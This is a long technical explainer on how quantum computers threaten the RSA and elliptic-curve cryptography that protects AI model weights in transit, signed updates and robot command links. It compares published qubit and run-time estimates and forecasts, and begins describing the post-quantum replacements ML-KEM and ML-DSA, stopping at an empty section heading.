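# Protecting model weights and robot command links against future quantum computers

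## What protects weights, updates and robot commands today, and what a quantum computer would break

Companies that build AI systems and robots use cryptography to keep a model's weights secret when sending them over networks that strangers can read and tamper with. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without paying for that training. Computers also use cryptography to check that a software update or model file came from its developer and hasn't been altered, and robots use it to check that commands came from their operator and not an impostor.

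Two kinds of cryptography protect weights, updates and robot commands. Symmetric cryptography encrypts and decrypts with the same secret key. The most common example, AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits and is fast enough for files of any size, but both ends must first obtain the same key. In public-key cryptography, each party publishes one key and keeps a matching key private. Two parties with no shared secret can then agree on one over an open line, and one party can sign a file so that everyone else can check the signature. Most public-key cryptography in use today is either RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or elliptic-curve cryptography.

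A quantum computer stores information in quantum states called qubits and can solve certain mathematical problems far faster than any ordinary machine, including the problems that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography rely on. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) reports that current devices have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits, and that an attack on real keys would need hundreds of thousands of high-quality ones. A machine capable of such an attack is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC). Nobody has built one, and estimates in *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography*, from the US standards agency NIST, range from 2030 to more than thirty years away. The intended replacement for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography is post-quantum cryptography (PQC),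 which consists of public-key algorithms that run on ordinary computers and are meant to resist quantum attack.

### One connection, step by step

Suppose an AI company copies a weight file from a storage server in one data centre to a computer in another. The connection will probably use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web pages. The order of messages below follows the current specification, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*.

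Before anyone connects, the storage server needs a certificate, a short file containing the server's name and public key. A certification authority signs this file. The receiving computer, called the client, already holds the authority's public key.

The client then opens the connection with a random number, a list of the symmetric ciphers it supports and a "key share". The server replies with its own key share. On an elliptic curve, both sides start from the same public point G. The client picks a secret whole number a and sends A = aG, which means G added to itself a times. The server picks b and sends B = bG. The client computes aB, the server computes bA, and both get the same point, abG. An eavesdropper sees G, A and B, but needs a or b to compute abG. Finding a from A is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and no published method solves it in practical time on ordinary computers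 for the curves in common use.

This is called the key exchange, and it produces the session key. Strictly, TLS derives several keys from the shared point, for different directions and purposes, but anyone who learned the shared point could derive them all. Both sides now encrypt everything they send. The server sends its certificate and a signature over the handshake so far, made with the private key that matches the certificate. The client checks both, because otherwise an impostor could sit between the two machines and run a separate key exchange with each. Each side also sends a short code, computed from the shared secrets and all the earlier messages, which exposes any tampering with those messages.

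The server then splits the weight file into records and encrypts each one with the session key, in a mode that also makes any altered record fail a check on arrival. So public-key cryptography handles a few kilobytes at the start, and symmetric cryptography handles the rest, which can be terabytes.

The two machines can throw away a and b once the connection ends. A thief who steals the server's private key next year then cannot read a recording made this year, a property called forward secrecy. The specification also forbids using one key share in two connections. But both key shares crossed the network unencrypted, so they are in the recording, and forward secrecy does not protect it from someone who can compute a from A.

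TLS also has a mode that skips the public-key step and starts from a secret that both sides already hold, called a pre-shared key. If an engineer installed that key by hand, and it is random rather than a password, Shor's algorithm (below) would not help an attacker decrypt a recording of the connection. However, this mode lacks forward secrecy, and someone has to install keys on every device. If the pre-shared key instead comes from an earlier TLS connection, it is only as safe as the key exchange that produced it.

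### One signed file

A signature has to work even without a connection, because a software update may reach a device through a mirror site, a local server or a technician's memory stick, and the device still has to verify who issued it.

The developer's release computer runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which reduces a file of any length to 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The release computer then uses the hash and the developer's private signing key to produce a signature, and the developer publishes the file and signature together. The receiving device also hashes the file and uses the developer's public key to check the signature against that hash. If the check succeeds, the device installs the file.

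The device must already have the public key from a source it can trust. Often the manufacturer fixes the key, or a fingerprint of it, in the device's memory at the factory. This is the device's root of trust, and every later decision about what software to accept depends on it.

A symmetric key could do the checking too, and faster, but then every device able to check an update would also hold the secret needed to forge one. With a signature, a million robots can hold the public key and none of them can sign anything. That is a good reason to use public-key cryptography for updates, and it is also why the keys are hard to change afterwards. Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026), in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum...*, contrast TLS, with its throwaway keys and short-lived certificates, with code and firmware signing, where a trusted key may stay in place for more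 than a decade. (All of them have ties to a company that sells quantum-resistant products, though this particular point is not in dispute. Noel Grover, the lead author, is not the Lov Grover of the algorithm below.)

### Shor's algorithm and Grover's algorithm

An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. An elliptic-curve public key is a point A = aG, where G is a publicly known point and the number a is the private key. Finding the primes or a becomes infeasible on ordinary computers as the numbers grow. Żarski and colleagues put the best classical attack on 2048-bit RSA at about 2¹¹² operations, and the standard figure for a 256-bit elliptic curve is about 2¹²⁸.

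In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that solves both problems. In the usual constructions, the number of operations it needs rises roughly with the cube of the key length. Doubling an elliptic-curve key from 256 to 512 bits raises the classical attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2²⁵⁶, but Shor's algorithm needs only about eight times as many operations. Longer keys therefore add very little protection against a CRQC, so defenders have to replace the algorithms.

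Symmetric encryption has no comparable structure to exploit, so an attacker has to search for the key. The best general quantum method for that is Grover's algorithm of 1996, which finds the right key among N possibilities in about (π/4)√N trials. That is about 2⁶⁴ trials for AES-128 and 2¹²⁸ for AES-256. Many people conclude that quantum computers halve a key's effective length, which would make AES-128 as weak as a 64-bit cipher.

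Grover's trials must run one after another, which weakens this conclusion. The cryptography engineer Valsorda worked through the numbers in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* in April 2026. An ordinary key search finishes 65,536 times sooner when spread over 65,536 processors, but a Grover search spread over 65,536 quantum computers finishes only 256 times sooner, because its running time grows with the square root of the number of keys each machine searches. Valsorda calculates that even if an attacker's machines could perform one error-corrected operation every microsecond for ten years without a fault, breaking a single AES-128 key would take about 140 trillion quantum circuits running side by side, each with 724 error-corrected qubits.

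He estimates that breaking AES-128 would take about 4 × 10²³ times the computing resources needed to break a 256-bit elliptic curve with Shor's algorithm. This ratio somewhat favors his argument, because he multiplies running time by the number of qubits for AES but counts only operations for the curve. Counting qubits for both would make the ratio roughly a thousand times smaller, which would still leave AES-128 far out of reach. AES-256 needs 2⁶⁴ times as many trials as AES-128.

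To replace a signed file with a malicious one, an attacker needs a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, and Grover's algorithm would need about 2¹²⁸ sequential trials to find it. A collision, meaning any two files that share a hash, is easier to find, and it matters when an attacker can get a developer to sign a file that the attacker prepared. The *Quantum Security Reference*, from the specialist site PostQuantum.com, gives about 2⁸⁵ steps for a quantum collision search and calls the margin "marginal". But the algorithm behind that figure has to keep about 2⁸⁵ hash values, more than 10²⁷ bytes, in memory that the quantum computer can query. Valsorda treats SHA-256 as safe, and this memory requirement makes his the better argument.

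The official position is close to his. In their draft of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* for NIST, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) did not expect the migration to require new symmetric standards. The final version (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) likewise focuses the transition on signatures and key establishment. Żarski and colleagues report that several agencies still recommend AES-256 for data that must stay secret for a long time. That advice does no harm, but it doesn't protect a connection whose key exchange uses elliptic curves, because an attacker with a CRQC would solve the key exchange and get the AES key directly.

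### Recorded secrets and forged signatures

An eavesdropper can record an encrypted connection now and decrypt it once they have a CRQC. They would use the CRQC to recover the session key from the key shares at the start of the recording. This is called "harvest now, decrypt later". A company that later upgrades its key exchange can't protect traffic that has already been recorded. The US National Security Agency (NSA) said in a December 2026 press release that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Under TLS 1.3, each recorded connection would need a separate calculation, so the owner of an early, slow machine would have to choose which recordings to decrypt.

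A quantum computer would break signatures differently. The owner of a CRQC could compute a developer's private key from the public key and sign any file as the developer. That one calculation would work against every device that trusts the key. Recording signed files today doesn't help an attacker, though. If a robot correctly verified a genuine update in 2026, a later quantum computer can't change that. The attacker needs a working CRQC and a device that still accepts the old key at the time of the attack. Adding a post-quantum key isn't enough if the device still accepts signatures made with the old key, because an attacker could forge those.

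The signature in a TLS handshake is also vulnerable to forgery. Someone who recovered a server's private signing key could impersonate that server from then on, but could not use the key to decrypt sessions that had already ended.

Because of this difference, the work starts with key exchange and then moves to signatures. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, keeps that order but thinks the two are now about equally urgent, writing that post-quantum authentication "went from a later thing to a now thing". Signatures were already almost as urgent as key exchange for equipment with a long service life, because a root of trust that nobody can change has to be quantum-resistant when the device leaves the factory.

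### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca put the timing of recorded secrets into one line, and Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, is the usual citation for it. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to migrate to new cryptography, and z the number of years until a CRQC exists. The data are at risk if

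x + y > z.

An organisation keeps sending data under the old algorithms until its migration ends in y years, and the last of that data must stay secret for another x years.

Suppose a tax office must keep each return confidential for ten years after receiving it, converting its systems will take eight years, and a CRQC arrives in fifteen. Then x + y is 18, which exceeds 15. Returns filed in the first five years will no longer need to be secret when the CRQC arrives. But an eavesdropper who kept returns from the last three years of the migration could read some of them up to three years before their ten years are up. If the office finished converting in five years, no returns would be exposed. If the CRQC arrived in twelve years, every return filed between the end of the second year and the end of the migration would be exposed.

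For signatures, x does not matter because a forged update does its damage on arrival. The relevant comparison is between z and the time until the last device stops accepting the old key. In a fleet of robots, that time may be the whole working life of the oldest machine.

Mosca's z refers to quantum computers, but any other way of breaking the same algorithms would have the same effect. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, reported the same assurance from the two companies. Valsorda infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Hurst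 (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, since earlier NSA guidance had already specified larger keys. The public wording does not settle the question. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. If Valsorda is right, z for elliptic curves is shorter than any forecast of quantum hardware implies.

The table shows where each asset depends on public-key cryptography in a typical modern design. Older command links may lack some or all of these protections.

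| Asset | Public-key step | Symmetric step | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights in transit | Key exchange at the start of the connection; the server's certificate and signature | The session key encrypts and authenticates the file, usually with AES | Harvest now, decrypt later, starting with today's traffic. A forged server identity becomes possible only after the break |
| Signed models, software and updates | The developer's signature, which the device checks against a key it already trusts | A hash of the file (it uses no key, but NIST groups hash functions with symmetric cryptography) | Forgery after the break, against any device that still accepts the old key |
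| Command links to robots | Certificates and signatures that identify operator and robot; key exchange. Links with keys installed by hand have no public-key step | The session key encrypts and authenticates each command | Forgery after the break, by someone posing as the operator. Recorded commands and sensor data may also become readable later |

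## When a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves

The z in Mosca's inequality depends on how large a machine Shor's algorithm needs and how soon someone can build it. Researchers have published detailed estimates of the size, and those for RSA-2048 have fallen at least twentyfold since 2019. There is less evidence about when such a machine could be built, and much of it comes from companies that hope to build one.

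### Physical qubits, logical qubits and run time

A physical qubit is a real device, such as a superconducting circuit, a trapped ion (an electrically charged atom), or a neutral atom held in place by a laser beam. All of these make errors. Most of the designs below assume about one error in every thousand operations, but breaking a real key takes at least tens of millions of operations. Engineers therefore spread the state of one reliable qubit, called a logical qubit, over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly measures groups of physical qubits to find which have probably gone wrong, without revealing the stored state, and a conventional computer works out the correction.

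The best-known scheme is the surface code, which needs only a flat grid in which each qubit interacts with its neighbours. A code with distance d, a measure of its strength, can correct errors on up to (d − 1)/2 qubits at once. Each surface-code logical qubit uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits, so distance 7 takes 97 and distance 25 takes 1,249. A larger code helps only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, above which the extra qubits introduce more errors than the code removes. Below the threshold, each increase in distance divides the logical error rate by roughly the same factor.

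Newer codes, called quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes, pack many logical qubits into one block. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* puts the surface code at a few hundred to a few thousand physical qubits per logical qubit, and typical qLDPC codes at about ten. But qLDPC codes need distant qubits to interact, which suits atoms, which lasers can move during a calculation, better than circuits fixed in place on a chip.

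Run time depends mostly on how long each operation takes. One round of error-correcting measurements takes about a microsecond on a superconducting chip and a millisecond or more on machines that use atoms or ions. The control computer must also interpret the results before the next step can begin, and most estimates for fast machines assume this takes 10 microseconds. Shor's algorithm spends most of its time on one kind of logical operation, the Toffoli gate. If a machine performs these gates one after another, the run time is roughly their number multiplied by the time each one takes.

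### What the published estimates require

For several years, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) provided the standard estimate for breaking RSA-2048, which was 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. It assumed a flat grid of qubits, one error per thousand gates, a 1-microsecond cycle and a 10-microsecond reaction time. The design uses about 3 billion Toffoli gates, which would take 8.3 hours at one every 10 microseconds, so the control computer's reaction time alone accounts for roughly the whole estimated runtime.

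*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) keeps all of those hardware assumptions but lowers the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. Much of the reduction in qubits comes from running the machine for longer. The earlier estimate of 20 million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a full week is 168 million. The change still helps an attacker, because running a machine for longer is much easier than building one twenty times as large.

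In a later design, *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) replaced the surface code with qLDPC codes and estimated that the attack would take fewer than 100,000 qubits and about a month. They kept the same error rate, cycle time and reaction time, but their machine needs links between qubits that are not neighbours. With a slower, 1-millisecond cycle, they calculate that finishing in a month would take 2.7 million qubits at one error in ten thousand operations, or 9.5 million at one in a thousand. The 100,000-qubit figure is therefore too low by a factor of 27 or more for machines built from atoms or ions, which have slower cycles.

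The smallest qubit estimate for breaking RSA in a practical run time comes from researchers mostly at Alice & Bob, a French company that builds "cat qubits". These superconducting circuits suppress bit flips, one of the two basic kinds of error, so the code only has to correct the other kind, phase flips. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 cat qubits and 3.14 days, in about ten runs of just under eight hours each. The estimate assumes that a qubit can go about 100 years without a bit flip. The researchers say that even two months, which would be enough for a much smaller calculation, is far beyond the lifetimes measured so far. If cat qubits last only about an hour between bit flips, they estimate that about 45,000 would be needed, which is still less than half the Pinnacle figure.

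Elliptic curves are easier to break than RSA because a 256-bit key is an eighth of the length of an RSA-2048 key and the calculation needs far fewer operations. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, mostly at Google, March 2026) estimates that a superconducting machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in minutes. It gives two versions of the circuit, one with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates and the other with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Physics World reports a run time of 18 minutes, or about nine if the machine has done part of the work in advance. Google kept the circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders confirm that circuits of this size exist without seeing them. The proof covers only the logical qubit and gate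 counts, and the conversion to physical qubits is an engineering estimate.

Designs with atoms and ions use far fewer qubits but take much longer. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Caltech and its spin-off Oratomic, estimates that breaking a 256-bit curve would take about 26,000 neutral atoms and 10 days. (The abstract gives "a few days", but the fastest time in the detailed results is 10 days.) The 10,000-qubit design in the title would be much slower, needing three years for a 256-bit curve and 120 years for RSA-2048, according to Physics World.

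In September 2026, Häner, Tripier and colleagues at the trapped-ion company IonQ estimated that computing a 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithm would take 19,397 qubits and 25.7 days per attempt (*Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*). They expect an attempt to succeed about 63% of the time, but the success rate they can prove is 40.7% (IonQ, *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint...*, 2026). If failed attempts start again from the beginning, the average time is about 41 days at the first rate and 63 days at the second.

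Pappalardo and colleagues also estimate that breaking a 256-bit curve would take 29,588 cat qubits and 61.8 minutes. They call this a rough upper bound because they reused parts they had designed for RSA. Oddly, the attack needs more qubits than their RSA design, though it finishes about 73 times sooner. *Performance Analysis of a Repetition Cat Code Architecture* (2023) had earlier estimated 126,133 cat qubits and nine hours for the same problem.

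Most of the curve estimates are for secp256k1, which Bitcoin uses, while Cain and colleagues used P-256, which is common in TLS. Both are 256-bit curves, and IonQ expects its method to carry over to the curves TLS uses.

| Target | Estimate | Physical qubits | Run time | Main hardware assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid, neighbour links only; 0.1% errors; 1 µs cycle |
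| RSA-2048 | Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as above |
| RSA-2048 | Webster and colleagues | Under 100,000 | About a month | 0.1% errors; 1 µs cycle; longer-range links |
| RSA-2048 | Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits; 0.05% phase flips; 1 µs cycle; about 100 years without a bit flip |
| RSA-2048 | Cain and colleagues | About 102,000 | 97 days | Neutral atoms that can move; 1 ms cycle |
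| 256-bit curve | Babbush and colleagues | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Superconducting grid, neighbour links only; 0.1% errors |
| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues | About 26,000 | 10 days | Neutral atoms that can move; 1 ms cycle |
| 256-bit curve | Häner and colleagues | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt | Trapped ions that can move; 29.5 ms cycle |
| 256-bit curve | Pappalardo and colleagues | 29,588 | 61.8 minutes | Cat qubits, as for RSA-2048 |

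The two Gidney figures are the best evidence that the resources needed for an attack have really fallen, since both are for the same hardware and only the method improved. Google's figure is also based on a fairly conventional machine. The estimates below 100,000 qubits mostly reduce the number of qubits by requiring better qubits or better connections between them.

### Fast machines and slow machines

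Babbush and colleagues divide quantum computers into "fast-clock" machines, which use superconducting, silicon or photonic qubits, and "slow-clock" machines, which use neutral atoms or ions. IonQ's slow-clock design performs 39 million Toffoli gates in 25.7 days, or about one every 57 milliseconds. The 2019 superconducting design would perform more than 5,000 in 57 milliseconds.

How much a quantum computer's speed matters depends on how long a key stays in use. A robot maker might keep the same update-signing key in its robots for fifteen years, while an operator's server might replace its signing key every hour. A slow machine would need a month or two to recover the robot maker's key, and could then forge updates for the rest of the fifteen years. It would be useless against the server, which would change its key about 600 times during one attempt. Google's machine could recover the server's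 key in 18 minutes and impersonate the server for the remaining 42. The cat-qubit machine would take 61.8 minutes, finishing about two minutes after the key was replaced.

Replacing keys often does not protect recorded traffic, but a machine's speed limits how many recorded connections its owner can read. The neutral-atom machine would recover about 36 keys a year at 10 days per key, and Google's would recover about 29,000 at 18 minutes per key. A connection that carried an entire model's weights would be an obvious target for the owner of a slow machine.

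An attacker can also shorten the attack by using more qubits. Pappalardo and colleagues calculate that increasing the number of cat qubits from 22,593 to 610,530 would cut the RSA-2048 run from 3.14 days to 1.25 hours.

If quantum computers built from atoms or ions are the first to break RSA or elliptic curves, Babbush and colleagues expect the early attacks to hit only public keys that have been exposed for a long time. Short-lived keys would then prevent forgery, but probably not for long, because the owners of the first machines would go on to build larger ones.

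### The hardware of late 2026

No existing machine comes close to the requirements in any row of the table. Gershteyn and Alber (2026), in *Quantum Horizon*, a study of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, put the largest machines of June 2026 at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, including IBM's Condor with 1,121 and Atom Computing's array with 1,180. They counted at most about a hundred logical qubits on any machine, with 96 in a system from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra. In December, Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reported a calculation on 70 error-corrected logical qubits that would take ordinary supercomputers years. An attack on a 256-bit curve needs at least 1,200 logical qubits, which would have to last far longer than 15 minutes on all but the fastest designs.

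Counts of logical qubits can mislead because the codes behind them vary widely in strength. The company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms in September, but Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that its distance-2 code can only detect errors, not correct them. A short program can discard runs with detected errors and try again, but a calculation with 39 million Toffoli gates would almost never finish a run without a detected error.

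Error rates are falling quickly. On Google's 105-qubit Willow chip, a distance-7 logical qubit lasted more than twice as long as the best physical qubit. Quantinuum, which builds trapped-ion machines, went further this autumn with its Helios processor. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, gives the record failure rate as one in 200,000. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, reports that each step up in code size cut logical errors about 12-fold on average, and considers speed the main constraint now. If each of the 39 million Toffoli gates in IonQ's design failed once in 200,000 times, an attempt would suffer about 195 failures. Three more 12-fold steps would bring that to about one failure in every nine attempts. The machine would also have to protect all 1,457 logical qubits while they are idle, and every step up in code size needs more physical qubits.

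Neutral atoms lead in number of qubits. Cain and colleagues cite an experiment that held 6,100 atoms in place with good stability, but nobody has computed with an array that size. Error-corrected calculations with atoms have used at most about 500. Cain and colleagues' design assumes a 1-millisecond cycle, but the experiment they build on took several milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds, their 10-day run would take 50 days. They also extrapolate the error rate of their largest code from simulations at other error rates, because a failure every hundred billion cycles is too rare to simulate directly.

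Several estimates also leave out problems that real machines have. Ivezic (2026) notes in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney's estimate assumes a grid with no faulty qubits. Real chips have defects, and routing the code around them takes extra qubits. The control computer also has to interpret measurements from hundreds of thousands of qubits within 10 microseconds and keep this up for days. IonQ's estimate leaves out less than most, since it includes lost ions and the time needed to move ions, which adds about 5% to the run.

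### Forecasts

The most widely quoted forecast is an annual survey for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies financial risk. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely it is that someone will build a machine that can break RSA-2048 in under 24 hours. The experts' average estimates were 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. The previous edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024), reported about 19–34% within ten years from 32 experts.

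The experts chose from a list of probability ranges. The first average in each pair counts every answer at the bottom of its range, and the second counts it at the top. Someone who chose the middle option, 30–70%, counts as 30% in the first average and 70% in the second. The spread from 28 to 49 therefore reflects the width of the options, and the experts disagreed far more than that. Ivezic (2026) writes in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions...* that 19 of the 26 put the ten-year chance above 5%, which leaves seven at 5% or less. Six put it above 70%. With so few people and such wide options, two or three experts changing their answers could account for a good part of the rise since 2024.

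The experts also answered before the most important papers of 2026 came out. The report is dated 9 March 2026, about three weeks before the Google and neutral-atom papers, and Ivezic says the survey closed before the Pinnacle paper too. The experts knew about Gidney's 2025 estimate, and several mentioned it as a reason to expect a CRQC sooner.

The wording of the survey question matters at least as much. It asks about breaking RSA-2048 in under 24 hours, which is a hard test. Gidney's machine, estimated to take less than a week, would not meet it, and neither would the Pinnacle, neutral-atom and basic cat-qubit designs. But a machine that took a month to break an elliptic-curve key could be used to forge updates for a fleet of robots whose root of trust relies on that key. The survey therefore probably understates the chance of a machine that threatens long-lived elliptic-curve keys.

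Gershteyn and Alber get later dates from a Monte Carlo model, which runs the same calculation thousands of times with randomly varied inputs. They assume that the number of physical qubits in the best machine doubles every 1 to 2.5 years, that the number needed for an attack halves every 4 to 20 years, and that engineers then need another 2 to 12 years to turn enough physical qubits into a working fault-tolerant machine. Giving this hardware forecast and the expert surveys equal weight, they estimate about a one-in-six chance of a CRQC by 2035, nearly 30% by 2040 and about 60% by 2050.

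The model combines expert surveys, which centre on 2038–2040, with a hardware calculation that centres on about 2052. The resulting forecast has a peak for each, and its median, about 2046, falls in the dip between them, so Gershteyn and Alber advise against using the median as a prediction. Raising the weight on the surveys from a quarter to three-quarters moves the 2035 figure from 8% to 24%, so the one-in-six figure depends largely on how much they trust experts over hardware trends.

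The hardware half of their model also starts from a high requirement. They quote a range of 0.5 to 320 million physical qubits for a 256-bit curve and treat Google's figure as the most aggressive estimate of 2026, although the neutral-atom paper, with a figure about twenty times lower, had already been out for two months. At their rates, growing from 1,200 qubits to Google's 500,000 takes nearly nine doublings, or 9 to 22 years. Growing to the neutral-atom design's 26,000 takes between four and five doublings, or 4 to 11 years. The readiness lag adds to both, and it may need to be longer for the neutral-atom design because more of that design is untested. Even so, including the small designs would probably give earlier dates.

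Grover and colleagues give one of the earlier estimates, with the risk to RSA passing 50% between 2029 and 2032. They chose the parameters themselves and assumed that AI will speed up both the hardware and the algorithms. Their dates therefore show when RSA would be at risk if progress is fast, but they are weak evidence that progress will be that fast.

Nearly everyone who publishes these figures gains if people believe a CRQC is close. Google, IonQ, Alice & Bob and Oratomic are developing quantum computers, and Iceberg Quantum, where the Pinnacle researchers work, designs architectures for them. IonQ also sells post-quantum cryptography, and *IonQ Compiles Shor's Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* (2026) notes that IonQ released its estimate on the day of its investor meeting and a product launch. Its chief executive expects a machine with 10,000 physical qubits in 2027, but that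 forecast is equally a sales target. Mosca and Piani work at evolutionQ, which sells quantum-safe products, as the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses. Ivezic, who criticises the survey for lagging behind the research, runs a consulting firm in the field. Gershteyn and Alber list biomedical and AI organisations as their employers. These interests don't make the qubit counts wrong, and other researchers can check the published designs. Roadmaps and dates deserve more suspicion because they are much harder to check.

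Sceptics mostly point out that a design is far from a working machine. Maria Violaris, a quantum physicist at the company Oxford Quantum Circuits, told Physics World that the smallest neutral-atom design relies mostly on features that laboratories have demonstrated separately, while the faster 26,000-atom design needs "future innovation". Nobody has yet combined separately proven parts in one machine and run it for days without a fatal error, which is why Gershteyn and Alber add a lag of up to twelve years. Bill Coish, a physicist at McGill University and one of the 26 experts, listed a scaling obstacle for each kind of hardware, including lost photons in photonic machines, poor connections between superconducting chips and the slow speed of neutral atoms. He called the limits "primarily at the level of engineering" and still expects someone to break RSA within 15 to 20 years.

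Past forecasts are also a reason for caution. Experts surveyed from 2019 to 2021 gave higher odds for the mid-2030s than those in the latest survey. The odds fell in 2022 and 2023, then rose again. Experts' estimates have changed with the mood of the field as well as its results. On the other hand, most of the 22 experts who answered a question about secret research thought it could shift the date by two years or more.

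A public demonstration on a smaller key might not give much warning. Pappalardo and colleagues propose an intermediate test, breaking an obsolete 512-bit key exchange that ordinary computers can already break, and estimate that it would take 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes. Their designs for breaking RSA-2048 and 256-bit curves need only about three to four and a half times as many qubits. At the growth rates in Gershteyn and Alber's model, the larger machine would follow two to five years after the test, provided that cat qubits by then also resisted bit flips for much longer.

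## The replacement algorithms and how far they can be trusted

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, after an open competition that began in 2016. ML-KEM takes over key exchange, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA take over signatures. NIST had already approved two other signature schemes, LMS and XMSS, for restricted uses in 2020. Most organisations plan to rely mainly on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, whose security depends on closely related lattice problems. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that in theory weakens some problems in that family, though it is useless at the sizes the standards use.

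### How ML-KEM and ML-DSA work

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Given only an awkward description of the grid, nobody knows an efficient way to find the grid point closest to an arbitrary location. Cryptographers usually write the problem as equations. Take a public table of random numbers A, a secret list of small numbers s and a list of small random errors e, and calculate

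t = As + e,

keeping only remainders after division by a fixed number q. Without the errors, anyone could work out s from A and t with school algebra. With them, no efficient method is known once the table is large. This is the learning with errors problem (LWE).

In an ML-KEM key exchange, the client sends t and a 32-byte seed from which the server can generate A. The server picks a random 256-bit message m and three lists of small random numbers, r, e₁ and e₂. It sends back

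u = Aᵀr + e₁ and v = t·r + e₂ + (q/2)m,

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The client then calculates v − s·u. The large terms cancel, which leaves (q/2)m plus some small errors. Each position is therefore close to 0 if that bit of m is 0 and close to q/2 if it is 1, so the client can round and recover m. Both sides hash m to get their shared secret.

This example shows the arithmetic with single numbers and q = 101. With A = 37, s = 3 and e = 1, t = 112, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 101. To send a 1, which it writes as 50, the server picks r = 2, e₁ = −1 and e₂ = −1, then sends u = 73 and v = 71. The client calculates 71 − 3 × 73 = −148, which becomes 54 after adding 202. That is closer to 50 than to 0, so the bit is 1. An eavesdropper could try every value of s in this example, but ML-KEM uses q = 3,329 and between 512 and 1,024 secret numbers. Its rounding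 fails less than once in 2¹³⁸ exchanges.

A table for 768 secret numbers would normally have 589,824 independent entries. ML-KEM builds its table from square blocks of 256 by 256 numbers, and the first row of each block determines all the others, which leaves only 2,304 independent entries. This pattern makes the calculation much faster and the messages much shorter, but it could also help an attacker. Cryptographers call the block size the degree, n, and the number of blocks along each side the rank, k. ML-KEM always uses n = 256. Raising k from 2 to 3 to 4 makes it stronger and gives ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024. Cryptographers call lattices with this kind of pattern structured and those without it unstructured.

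ML-DSA uses blocks of the same degree. Its public key consists of A and t = As₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are small and secret. To sign a message, the signer picks a random list y, calculates Ay, and hashes the leading digits of Ay together with the message to get a challenge c. The main part of the signature is z = y + cs₁. A verifier calculates Az − ct, which equals Ay − cs₂. Because cs₂ is small, the leading digits match those of Ay, and hashing them with the message gives c again.

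The random y hides s₁ only if z stays within a certain range. The signer discards any z outside that range and starts again, so a signature takes about four or five attempts on average. Signing time therefore varies, but verification time does not. A forger without s₁ would have to solve lattice problems. The ML-DSA standard gives these as the module version of LWE and "a nonstandard variant" of a related problem (Bureaucracy Times, *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built*, 2026).

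### Signatures from hash functions

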